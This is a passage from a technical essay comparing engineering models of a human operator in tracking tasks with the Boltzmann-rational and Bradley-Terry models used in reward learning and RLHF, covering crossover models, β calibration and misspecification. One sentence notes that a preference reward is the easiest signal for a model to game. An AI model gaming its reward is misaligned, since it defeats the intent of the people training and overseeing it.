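# What engineering models of the human operator reveal about assumptions in preference learning

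## What are the two kinds of human model, and what is each for?

A model of the human operator is a mathematical description of how a person steers a machine, including how the hand responds, and how soon, when the eye sees that the machine is off course. Control engineers have built such models since the 1940s and used them to design guns, aircraft and cars. Preference learning, a younger branch of AI research, also needs a mathematical description of a person. It tries to infer what someone wants from what they do or choose, so that engineers can train a robot or a language model accordingly. Both fields reduce a person to a formula with a few adjustable numbers. Control engineers tested their models for decades in experiments where the person's goal was known, so their results are a useful check on the assumptions that preference learning makes about people. Few published works compare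 the two fields.

### A person in a control loop

In compensatory tracking, a person, called the operator, uses a small stick to keep a moving dot on a fixed line on a screen. The distance between the dot and the line is the error. It depends on the forcing function, an external signal that the experimenter makes random-looking, and on the controlled element, the machine that the stick operates. The screen shows only the difference between the signal and the machine's output, so the operator sees how far off the machine is at that moment but not where the target is heading. The task forms a feedback loop because the stick moves the machine, the machine changes the error, and the operator responds to the new error. The lecture slides of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II* label the two compared signals "what you want" and "where you are".

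The gain of a component in such a loop is the number by which it multiplies its input, so an operator with a gain of two moves the stick two centimetres for every centimetre of error. The delay is the time between a change in the input and the resulting change in the output. An integrator accumulates its input over time. For example, a car's heading keeps changing while the steering wheel is held at an angle, because the wheel sets the rate of turn, not the direction.

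To characterise any of these, engineers feed in a sine wave. A linear component (one that responds to two inputs together with the sum of its separate responses) outputs a sine wave of the same frequency, but its size may change and it may be shifted in time. The size ratios and shifts at all frequencies make up the component's frequency response, and the transfer function is the formula that generates them. For an integrator the formula is $Y_c = K_c/s$, where $K_c$ is the gain and $s$ stands for frequency. Its output shrinks as the input gets faster, and lags the input by a quarter of a cycle. A pure delay doesn't change the wave's size, but its lag takes up more of the cycle as frequency increases. A delay of 0.14 seconds is about 5 degrees of a wave that takes ten seconds and about 100 degrees of one that takes half a second. The transfer functions of components in a chain multiply, so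 the operator's formula $Y_p$ times the machine's $Y_c$ describes one full trip around the loop.

A delayed correction can make the error worse. Once the total lag reaches half a cycle, each correction arrives after the error has swung the other way, and if the gain around the loop is still above one at that frequency, the swings grow. The frequency at which the loop gain equals one is the crossover frequency, $\omega_c$, which measures how tightly the operator controls. A loop made of a gain, an integrator and a delay $\tau$ is stable only while $\tau\omega_c$ stays below $\pi/2$, however much the operator wants to reduce the error. With a delay of 0.14 seconds, the limit on $\omega_c$ is about 11 radians per second, a little under two cycles per second. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the upper end of the range that MIT OpenCourseWare gives as typical, the limit is about 6 radians per second.

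McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, worked through a recording of exactly this task. A professional instructor pilot gripped a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger, watched the error on a cathode ray tube, and controlled an integrator simulated on an analogue computer. The trace of the stick looked very much like a scaled copy of the error, 0.14 seconds late:

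$$c(t) \approx K_p\, e(t - 0.14)$$

$c$ is the operator's output, $e$ the error and $K_p$ the operator's gain. When McRuer and Krendel slid one trace back by that interval, the two nearly coincided, apart from small random-looking wiggles. The linear rule is the operator's describing function, and the wiggles are the remnant, the part of the output that the rule does not explain. Engineers prefer "describing function" to "transfer function" because the rule is an approximation, good for one kind of input in one kind of task. The example is modest evidence because it comes from one highly trained man and the delay was read off by eye. His rule also changed when the controlled element changed, which is why the crossover model, the best-known regularity in the field, describes the operator and the machine jointly.

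The task also elicits people's most regular behavior. Its random-looking signals stop the operator from anticipating, and according to MIT OpenCourseWare, people behave most linearly when the input is random.

### Why engineers wanted a formula for the pilot

Aviation had the problem from the start. Wilbur Wright told an audience of engineers in 1901 that wings and engines were already good enough, and that balancing and steering remained to be solved. Before the Second World War, Koppen pointed out that the motion of a piloted aeroplane depends on both the pilot and the aeroplane, so a designer had to know something about the pilot. But in a 1930 report for Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan thought the mathematics nearly impossible, because a pilot who controls one machine by a certain rule will change the rule, perhaps without noticing, on the next. McRuer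 and Krendel, who tell this history, agreed that pilots adapt but thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody yet had a usable theory of feedback control.

Bissell's history of automatic control traces the coherent body of control theory that emerged during the Second World War to the demand for high-performance gun control. On a motor-driven gun, the layer, whose job was to keep the gun pointed at a target, did what was effectively a tracking task, watching the aiming error and working a handle to correct it. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at the British firm Metropolitan-Vickers, was already designing gun controls by frequency response and lectured on the method in 1942, as *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain* recounts. He then applied the same methods to the layer. He hoped the layer's movements would follow from the error by a roughly linear law, because engineers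 could then use their existing theory of automatic servomechanisms for a control loop that included a person.

The law was nonlinear, with jerky and haphazard variations, but a linear approximation was good enough to be useful. Tustin kept the approximation and added a separate term for what it left out. The approximation was the origin of the describing function, and the added term was the origin of the remnant. Working independently, A. Sobczyk and R. S. Phillips at the MIT Radiation Laboratory and H. K. Weiss at Aberdeen Proving Ground made the same near-linear assumption about American gunners.

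After the war the US Navy and Air Force paid for small research contracts on pilots. By 1957 researchers had enough measurements to publish predictive models, along with advice on which controlled elements suit a human being. The models were meant to help engineers predict how a pilot would behave with a proposed aircraft, so that they could change the design while it was still on paper. McRuer and Krendel therefore held that a model should state its variables and range of application, and that other researchers should be able to disprove it. They thought its best justification was that it predicted new experiments designed to push it past its original scope. In *Manual Control Cybernetics* (2017), Mulder, Pool and colleagues describe similar uses for modern models in training and the design of control interfaces. They also warn that accepted, universal models exist only for single-loop compensatory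 tracking by well-trained operators.

### A formula for choices

Preference learning starts from a reward function, a rule $r$ that assigns a number to each outcome or each course of behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Given a reward function, reinforcement learning can search for a policy that collects a lot of reward, but the reward function is hard to write down. In an example from the teaching slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, people can easily tell which of two backflips is better, but very few could define a good backflip as an equation.

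So the reward has to come from people, and that requires an assumption about how rewards show up in behaviour. Assuming that people always pick the best option is too brittle, since a single slip would rule out the true reward. The usual assumption is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. A person facing a set of options $C$ picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

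$\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work usually fixed $\beta$ at a convenient value, often by leaving it out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1.

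With two options this becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)])}$$

If A is worth 3, B is worth 2, and $\beta$ is 1, the person picks A 73% of the time. Widening the gap from 1 to 3 raises this to 95%, while keeping the gap at 1 and doubling $\beta$ raises it to 88%. With $\beta$ back at 1, rewards of 103 and 102 give 73% again, because only the difference counts. The formula therefore implies that people slip often when two options are nearly equal in value and rarely when they are far apart, and that nothing else about the choice makes any difference.

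The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option version of the formula in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the general version from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. The economist Gérard Debreu soon objected. If an exact copy of B is added to the 73% case, the formula gives A only 58%, although someone who prefers A has no obvious reason to choose it less often because there are two copies of B.

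Reward learning adopted the model after starting from the stricter assumption that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues trace the field back to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 problem of recovering an objective from optimal control behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, brought the idea into AI and kept the assumption. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, infinitely many reward functions fit any such demonstration. One of them always assigns zero reward to everything.

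Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to choose among them in 2008. Describe each trajectory, or course of behaviour over time, by features $\phi$, such as the miles of motorway in a driving route. Look for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrator's. Many distributions will, so take the one with maximum entropy, which commits to the least beyond what the data show. That distribution has the form

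$$P(\xi) \propto \exp(w \cdot \phi(\xi))$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory and the weights $w$ define the reward. The weights then come from maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The result is the noisy-rational model with $\beta$ folded into the weights, an equivalence that *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) states outright. Most current algorithms, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), assume a demonstrator who is optimal, Boltzmann-rational, or follows a close relative of Ziebart's rule designed for environments with chance events.

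Ziebart derived the exponential from a principle about incomplete information, not from observations of human error. Other derivations are also theoretical. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula for an agent who settles for a reward within some margin of the best. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a derivation for an agent who must spend energy to find out which actions are good. That paper also cites studies that used the model to explain how people bet and which parts of an advert they look at. These studies provide real empirical support, though betting is rather different from demonstrating a task to a robot or grading an essay.

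### Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

The formula was so attractive because it applies to many kinds of human behaviour, which Jeon and colleagues showed can be interpreted as a "reward-rational implicit choice". This interpretation requires only the set of options the person was choosing from, whether or not anyone listed them, and a grounding function $\psi$. The reward function can only score robot trajectories, so $\psi$ translates each option into one. The probability of a choice $c$ is then proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))$.

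In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown, and the grounding leaves them unchanged. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. In a correction, the person pushes a moving robot arm aside. The options are all the pushes they could have given, and the grounding maps each push to the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position. Even switching the robot off counts as a choice between letting it carry on and having it stop where it is.

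Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world, where a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, their choice can show that they want the robot to stay off the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration does give information about the goal, because the person could have shown a path that missed it. This extra information depends entirely on which options the modeller assumes the person had. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes an implicit set of options, so the modeller may get it wrong and infer a worse reward. Ghosal and colleagues depart from the original by treating a demonstration as a series of choices among single actions, because a person cannot select a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens next.

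Inference then runs by Bayes' rule. Start with some belief over reward functions, and after each choice raise the weight of those that made the choice likely:

$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)\, P(r)$$

### Where the model is in use now

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents from human comparisons of short clips, with no hand-written reward. Others carried the method over to text summaries and then to assistants that follow instructions, and it became reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard pipeline. Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples, people compare its responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and reinforcement learning then optimises the language model against those predictions. The reward model learns by minimising

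$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^w) - r(x, y^l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ and $y^l$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is Bradley-Terry with $\beta$ set to 1.

RLHF no longer dominates training as it did in 2023. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition), a book surveying the field, describes it as one component alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's published training recipe, has eight stages. It uses RLHF to improve open-ended quality that no program can check, and puts it last because a preference reward is the easiest for the model to game. The RLHF stage raised the win rate on a benchmark of hard open-ended prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%,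 and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%.

In 2026 the preference stage still commonly relies on Bradley-Terry, though it does not have to. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) presents the Bradley-Terry loss as part of the standard recipe. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used a scaled version of that loss to train reward models on human-annotated comparisons, and also trained newer generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. *RRC* (2026) then compared generative and conventional reward models on 40,500 examples from the same collection, for open-ended tasks where verifiable rules cannot supply the reward. Another alternative, direct preference optimization, has no separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption in its training objective.

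Practitioners may not take the formula literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, useful because the loss is simple, and cautions against reading the score as an absolute measure of value. Preference labels also come from language models as well as people, and in those cases the "human" model is a model of software.

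### Known goals and unknown goals

Both fields have a formula that links a goal to behaviour, but they use it in opposite directions. Engineers knew the goal was to keep the error small, because they had set it. They used the goal and the controlled element to predict the stick movements, then compared the prediction with the recording. Researchers in preference learning start with recorded behaviour or comparisons and have to infer the goal.

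RLHF can be called an inverse problem because the reward model is fitted by working back from annotators' answers to the rewards that would have produced them. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the whole procedure as inferring a latent reward from noisy preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not call it an inverse problem, on the grounds that the analyst learns from judgments and does not try to rationalise observed behaviour. This is a difference in the data, since an annotator answers a question on request while a demonstrator is carrying out a task.

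The direction matters most when the human model is wrong. An engineer with a bad model sees that the predicted stick movements differ from the recorded ones. A preference learner has no independent record of the goal to check against, unless someone provides one. Ghosal and colleagues did so to estimate $\beta$. They gave people a known reward function, asked for feedback that served it, and fitted the coefficient to the answers.

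The instructor pilot's machine trailed the target slightly. Someone who knows he was trying to keep the error at zero will attribute this to his reaction delay. Suppose another observer has the recording but does not know his instructions, and assumes a noisily optimal operator with no delay. This hypothetical observer can explain the lag only through the reward function, and could well conclude that the pilot likes to follow at a distance or dislikes moving the stick. The mistaken reward might still fit the recording very well.

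## Does a person follow the same rule whatever they are controlling?

Pilots change their rule from one machine to the next, as Crowley and Skan recognised in 1930 when they judged a pilot's possible laws of control "too numerous for a general analysis". McRuer and Krendel thought the problem was even harder, because practice, fatigue, instructions and the surroundings also change a pilot's behaviour. Control engineers nevertheless found a simple rule behind the changes by describing the pilot and the machine together.

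### Six machines, one loop

McRuer and Krendel compared recordings of the same compensatory tracking task, in which the operator tries to keep an error small, on six machines. On the simplest machine, the stick's position sets the output's position. On a rate machine, like the one the instructor pilot controlled in the earlier example, the stick sets how fast the output moves. On an acceleration machine, it sets how fast that speed changes, as in a spacecraft with its damper off, where the pilot has to push the stick the other way to stop a turn. The other three machines have a lag, an instability, or both. The output of an unstable machine keeps moving further off target unless someone corrects it, like the heading of an oversteering car above its critical speed.

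| Controlled element $Y_c$ | Operator's rule $Y_p$ | Product $Y_pY_c$ | Delay $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position: $K_c$ | $K_p e^{-\tau s}/s$ | $\omega_c e^{-\tau s}/s$ | 0.18 s |
| Rate: $K_c/s$ | $K_p e^{-\tau s}$ | $\omega_c e^{-\tau s}/s$ | 0.14 s |
| Rate with lag: $K_c/[s(s+3)]$ | $K_p(s+3)e^{-\tau s}$ | $\omega_c e^{-\tau s}/s$ | 0.16 s |
| Acceleration: $K_c/s^2$ | $K_p s\,e^{-\tau s}$ | $\omega_c e^{-\tau s}/s$ | 0.43 s |
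| Unstable: $K_c/(s-2)$ | $K_p e^{-\tau s}$ | $\omega_c e^{-\tau s}/(s-2)$ | 0.07 s |
| Unstable with lag: $K_c/[(s+3)(s-1.5)]$ | $K_p(s+3)e^{-\tau s}$ | $\omega_c e^{-\tau s}/(s-1.5)$ | 0.20 s |

On the rate machine the stick trace was a delayed copy of the error. On the position machine it looked like the running total of the error, so the operator was acting as an integrator. On the acceleration machine the running total of the stick trace looked like the delayed error, which means that the stick was following the error's speed, and the operator was acting as a differentiator. These are three quite different rules. But when each is multiplied by the formula of its machine, the differences cancel. Four of the six products have the same form, and the two unstable cases approach it at frequencies well above their rate of divergence. The common form is the crossover model:

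$$Y_p(j\omega)\,Y_c(j\omega) \approx \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-j\omega\tau}}{j\omega}$$

Here $\omega$ is frequency and $j$ is the square root of minus one, which represents shifts in time. The gain around the loop is $\omega_c/\omega$, so it equals one at the crossover frequency and halves whenever the frequency doubles. The integrator adds a lag of a quarter of a cycle, and the delay adds $\omega\tau$ radians.

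An operator in a feedback loop has little choice but to change rules when the machine changes. A pure gain, the rule that works on the rate machine, fails on the acceleration machine. That machine lags by half a cycle at every frequency, so any further delay makes the loop unstable, however gently the operator moves the stick. Responding to the error's speed recovers a quarter of a cycle. A pure gain also fails on the position machine, because the loop gain would then be the same at all frequencies, including the one at which the delay amounts to half a cycle. The loop would be stable only if the gain stayed below one, which would leave more than half of even the slowest target movement as error. Integrating the error instead gives a high gain for slow movements and a low gain for fast ones.

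The six recordings are illustrations and are weak evidence by themselves. Five came from the instructor pilot, and the position case came from a relatively untrained non-pilot. McRuer and Krendel again read the delays off by eye.

### How the operator adjusts

McRuer and Krendel used much larger sets of measurements to compile adjustment rules for predicting the operator's formula on a machine before measuring it. The first step is to choose whether the operator integrates, scales, differentiates, or does some blend of these. The right form makes the loop gain inversely proportional to frequency around crossover, keeps it high for slow movements, and leaves the loop stable over a wide range of operator gains.

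The engineer next estimates the delay, starting from a base value for a target that hardly moves. This ranges from about 0.3 seconds when the operator integrates the error to about 0.8 seconds when the operator has to respond to the error's acceleration. People find responding to acceleration extremely difficult and cannot keep it up for long. The engineer then subtracts 0.08 seconds for every radian per second of the forcing function's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it contains, because operators tense their muscles when the target moves faster, and tense muscles respond sooner. Finally, the engineer sets the crossover frequency at the point where the loop would be on the edge of instability with the base delay. The actual delay is shorter, so the loop has some stability margin.

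Anticipation therefore lengthens the operator's delay. An operator anticipates by responding to the error's speed, which indicates where the error is about to be. For the instructor pilot, this increased the delay from 0.14 to 0.43 seconds. The milder anticipation needed for the rate machine with a lag added only 0.02 seconds. The delay was shortest with the unstable machine without a lag, which needed no anticipation.

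The machine's gain, by contrast, has almost no effect on the loop. If an engineer doubles $K_c$, so that the same push moves the dot twice as fast, the operator soon halves $K_p$ and $\omega_c$ stays where it was. Someone who measured only the operator would find the person half as responsive as before, even though the engineer had changed only the sensitivity of the stick.

Operators also respond less strongly to error when the target moves too fast for them. Normally a higher crossover frequency means a smaller error. But once the target's bandwidth comes close to the crossover frequency, trying harder to follow it makes the error larger, and operators reduce their gain sharply. An observer who did not know this might think they had stopped caring about the error.

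The measurements behind these rules came from spectral analysis, which compares the signals frequency by frequency, and not from matching traces by eye. For a forcing function with a bandwidth of 2.5 radians per second, the fitted values were $\omega_c = 4.75$ radians per second and $\tau = 0.18$ seconds on a rate machine, and 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds on an acceleration machine. These give the phase margin, the extra lag that the loop could absorb at crossover before it became unstable:

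$$\varphi = \frac{\pi}{2} - \omega_c\tau$$

For rate control the margin is $1.571 - 0.855 = 0.716$ radians, or 41 degrees. For acceleration control it is $1.571 - 1.073 = 0.498$ radians, or 29 degrees. A loop with a smaller margin is more likely to oscillate, and the instructor pilot's trace on the acceleration machine did have a nearly regular swing that the target did not.

Dividing each margin by its crossover frequency converts it into a time, which is 0.15 seconds in both cases. The operators therefore left room for about the same additional delay in the acceleration loop, even though they ran it at a lower crossover frequency and with a smaller margin. The adjustment rules imply that the two times should be equal, because the correction for bandwidth does not depend on the machine. They give a time of 0.2 seconds, which is decent agreement for a calculation that an engineer can do by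 hand.

### How far the regularity holds

The evidence for the crossover model is broad for a model of human behaviour. McRuer and Krendel list nineteen sets of experiments, from Tustin's simulated gun turret to aircraft wheels, side sticks and rudder pedals. When different laboratories tested similar machines, their measurements agreed closely.

In *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*, Jackson (1967) had people control rate and acceleration machines while a circuit kept adjusting the model's gain and delay to reduce the squared difference between the model's output and the real output. Gain and delay both changed significantly with training and with the target's bandwidth, and varied between people and between machines, though the averages come from only three subjects. Still, with just these two adjustable numbers, the model described the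 loop's behaviour nearly as well as the best linear model with constant coefficients. Fifty years later, Mulder and colleagues still treat the crossover model as a crucial invariant of human control.

Only the form of the loop near crossover stays constant. The two numbers in the formula change with the machine, the target, the person and the amount of practice. The model is also inaccurate at frequencies far above or below crossover, although this rarely matters for predicting how the whole loop behaves. The operators were well-trained, highly motivated men giving the task their full attention, so the fitted values describe people at their best.

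On rate and acceleration machines, the same pilot's behaviour could vary a lot between runs at low frequencies, but it varied very little around the crossover frequency. On an unstable machine, the variation almost disappeared. Individual pilots also had consistent habits at low frequencies, where habits hardly affect performance or stability, and McRuer and Krendel call this personal "style". Behaviour was most regular where a mistake would have meant losing control of the machine. This makes it harder to learn about the person, because the most predictable behaviour mostly reflects the demands of the task.

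### One β for every task?

An engineer who measured $Y_p$ on a rate machine and assumed the same rule for an acceleration machine would wrongly predict that the pilot loses control. Reward learning allows behavior to change between machines, because a noisy-rational demonstrator favors high-reward actions and those differ from machine to machine. But $\beta$, which sets how reliably the person finds those actions, usually stays fixed. So $\beta$ is better compared with $\omega_c$ and $\tau$, which describe how well the operator does and which changed a good deal between the rate and acceleration machines.

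*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) explains that choices identify only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards. Someone with a $\beta$ of 2 who values two options at 3 and 2 chooses exactly like someone with a $\beta$ of 1 who values them at 6 and 4. Calling a person's $\beta$ high or low is therefore meaningless unless the reward scale is fixed. The operator's gain has a similar problem, since on a rate machine $\omega_c$ equals $K_pK_c$ and the loop as a whole reveals only the product. But engineers know $K_c$ because they chose it, so they can divide it out to find $K_p$.

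If all the data come from equally reliable people answering one kind of question, and nothing else fixes the scale of the rewards, then setting $\beta$ to 1 does no harm, because the fitted rewards rescale to compensate. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) sets $\beta$ to 1 for everyone in its main analysis and leaves individual values to an appendix. It offers one interpretation in which people with different levels of rationality adjust how long they think. This would be a crossover model for choices, in which people change their effort to keep their reliability the same. The paper acknowledges that people may find this adjustment difficult in practice.

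Using a single $\beta$ causes errors when reliability varies within the data, or when the modeller has already fixed the scale of the rewards. Suppose a robot learns from careful comparisons and clumsy demonstrations, and the learning algorithm assumes the same $\beta$ for both. It will then give the demonstrations too much weight. Rescaling the rewards cannot correct this, because both kinds of feedback come from the same reward function. For the same reason, the ratio between the two values of $\beta$ can be estimated even when neither value is meaningful alone.

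### Fitting β to the kind of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their simulated person wanted a robot to cross a ten-by-ten grid to a goal, and the reward function assigned a value to each of four tile colours. They scaled every reward function to the same overall size. The person gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping the robot somewhere along its path.

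To calibrate $\beta$, they gave the person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. They then used the fitted value to infer an unknown reward function from five further pieces of feedback. They scored the result by regret, which is 0 if a robot following the inferred reward does as well as one following the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than a robot moving at random. When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted $\beta$ gave clearly lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true value.

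The errors were lopsided. Assuming too high a $\beta$ did much more damage than assuming too low a one, and the formula explains why. If the person picks an option $c$ when the best option was $c^*$, the probability that the model gives to this choice under the true reward function $r^*$ is at most

$$\exp\big(\hat\beta\,[r^*(c) - r^*(c^*)]\big)$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the assumed coefficient. For an option that is worse by 1, the limit is 37% when $\hat\beta$ is 1 and 0.7% when $\hat\beta$ is 5. With the higher value, one slip can almost eliminate the true reward function from consideration. Too low a value makes the inference more cautious than it needs to be, but if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any $\hat\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when nobody can measure $\beta$.

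Real people also make systematic mistakes, so the simulations included demonstrators who were short-sighted, attended mainly to the most intense moments, or were too optimistic about what would happen next. For a demonstrator with both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with a fitted $\beta$, and 0.05 for a method given the exact biases, each with an uncertainty of around 0.1. Fitting $\beta$ did not help with the optimistic demonstrators.

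That failure occurred because the $\beta$ that best described an optimistic demonstrator varied with the reward function the demonstrator was pursuing. Calibration estimates $\beta$ with a known goal and applies it to an unknown one, so it depends on $\beta$ staying the same when the goal changes. For a short-sighted demonstrator, $\beta$ was about the same whichever reward function was being pursued, but this did not guarantee success. With extreme short-sightedness, many different reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well.

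Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by giving the controls slippery dynamics. For each reward function, they fitted $\beta$ to the data from the other four. Using the fitted value improved inference from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The fitted value helped most when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

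That last result arises because $\beta$ also determines whether a demonstration or a comparison is more informative. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative only when the person was reliable. A demonstration can reveal a lot because the person could have done so many other things, but a noisy person often picks one of the many options that reveal little about the reward. A well-chosen comparison leaves those options out, so comparisons could be more informative even when $\beta$ was the same for both. This counts against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons for every person.

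The user study comes closest here to changing the controlled element, because its controls were slippery. But the demonstrations differed from the comparisons in both the kind of feedback and the difficulty of the interface, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two. The study also did not have the same people do the same task with both easy and difficult controls. Control engineers routinely ran such tests and found, for example, that the delay is about 0.1 seconds longer with a stick that moves freely than with one that has a stiff spring.

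### Letting β vary within a dataset

Noisy rationality is still the most common model of human feedback, according to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), but several recent papers let reliability vary between people. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns the rewards together with a separate $\beta$, between −1 and 1, for each crowdworker. A worker with a $\beta$ of 0 is guessing. One with a negative $\beta$ tends to choose the worse item, so their answers are still informative once the algorithm reverses them. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) learns one coefficient for each group of annotators who share certain values, so it can model some groups as more decisive than others.

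Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and assign a $\beta$ to every single answer. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the answer, and the coefficient is then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspected bias at which an answer loses half its weight and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, for instance, an answer with a 10% chance of bias gets a $\beta$ of 0.98 and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. Horter and colleagues tried this on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. By default they marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. A model trained with the adjusted coefficients chose the unbiased answer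 more often than one trained without them, and its performance on unrelated tasks did not suffer.

This is useful evidence about handling bad data but less useful evidence about people, because the researchers constructed the preferences instead of collecting them from annotators. The coefficient also no longer describes how a person chooses, and instead works as a weight on the evidence. It depends on which answer the person gave, so the model's probabilities for the two answers need not add up to one. Someone also has to decide which answers count as biased. A question about probability has a correct answer to compare them with, but a question of taste may have none.

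Reliability can also change over time. Operators raise their crossover frequency and shorten their delay as they train. Control engineers usually waited until the measurements had settled, but a preference learner may not be able to. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who is still discovering what they like. It keeps $\beta$ constant and assumes that the person's estimate of the reward gets closer to the truth, so early choices are mistaken as well as noisy. The paper notes that raising $\beta$ over time could instead represent a person who explores at first and settles down later. A low $\beta$ makes early choices random, while a wrong estimate can make them consistently misleading.

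All these methods estimate reliability from data about the people or answers concerned. The adjustment rules went further and predicted the operator's delay on a new machine from the machine's formula and the bandwidth of the target. A comparable rule for $\beta$ would use features of the question, such as the length of the two responses or the time allowed, to predict how reliable people will be before anyone has answered it. Horter and colleagues cite earlier work that takes a step toward this by adjusting $\beta$ for estimated difficulty, using signals such as clicks and time spent.

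### A stable loop is not a stable preference

The tracking experiments behind the crossover model give no evidence that people's preferences stay constant when their behaviour changes. The form of the loop stayed constant because an operator who used the wrong rule would soon have seen the dot swing out of control. An annotator who prefers one kind of answer on Monday and another on Friday gets no comparable feedback. The experimenters also told operators what goal to pursue, so they could not have discovered whether people's own goals change with the situation. McRuer and Krendel count the operator's standard of good performance among the things that instructions can change.

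The experiments show that people can behave very differently while pursuing the same goal. Operators move the stick smoothly on the position machine, because they are integrating the error, and in something closer to pulses on the acceleration machine. An algorithm that didn't know which machine the stick was attached to, and inferred a reward function separately from each recording, might well conclude that the operator values gentle movements in one task and is indifferent to them in the other. In both tasks people had been told to keep the error small, but an observer would need the formula for the machine to see that goal in the recordings.

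## Do people act optimally within their limits?

The crossover model describes the loop that an operator and a machine eventually form. To predict how the operator would adjust to form it, engineers needed a separate list of rules, which suited a person with one display and one stick. In the late 1960s, David Kleinman, Sheldon Baron and William Levison, engineers at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, tried to derive the operator's behaviour from the single assumption that a trained and motivated operator does as well as human eyes, nerves and muscles allow. An engineer who knows the machine, the task and the human limits can then predict the operator's behaviour by calculating the best strategy within those limits. Engineers call this the optimal control model.

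Baron explains in *A Brief Overview of the Theory and Application* that the assumption also requires operators to understand the task and be able to tell how well they are doing. He equates the assumption with Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, but it is stronger. Simon thought that people with limited minds usually settle for an option that is good enough, whereas the operator is assumed to find the best strategy that the limits allow. AI researchers call the stronger idea bounded optimality. Under Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's 1995 definition, an agent is boundedly optimal if no other program that its hardware could run would do better in its environment.

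### From the display to the hand

The calculation starts with the machine:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Ew, \qquad y = Cx$$

Here $x$ is a list of numbers describing the machine's condition, such as its position and speed, and a dot means a rate of change. The operator's stick position is $u$, random disturbances are $w$, and $y$ is what the operator can see. The matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $E$ link these quantities. In a tracking task, $y$ contains the error and its rate of change. *Towards Modeling Human Information Processing and Control in Economic Systems* (Kleinman, 1974) assumes that people can see how fast a displayed quantity is changing, but not its acceleration.

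The operator perceives a late and noisy version of the display:

$$y_p(t) = y(t-\tau) + v_y(t-\tau)$$

The delay $\tau$ stands for all the delays in seeing, thinking and moving. The observation noise $v_y$ is a random error in perception that grows with the size of the displayed quantity.

From these late glimpses, the operator has to work out what the machine is doing. In the model, a Kalman filter does this. It is a standard algorithm for estimating the state of a moving system from noisy measurements, and it keeps a running estimate $p$ of the machine's condition $\tau$ seconds ago:

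$$\dot p(t) = A\,p(t) + B\,\hat u(t-\tau) + K\,[\,y_p(t) - C\,p(t)\,]$$

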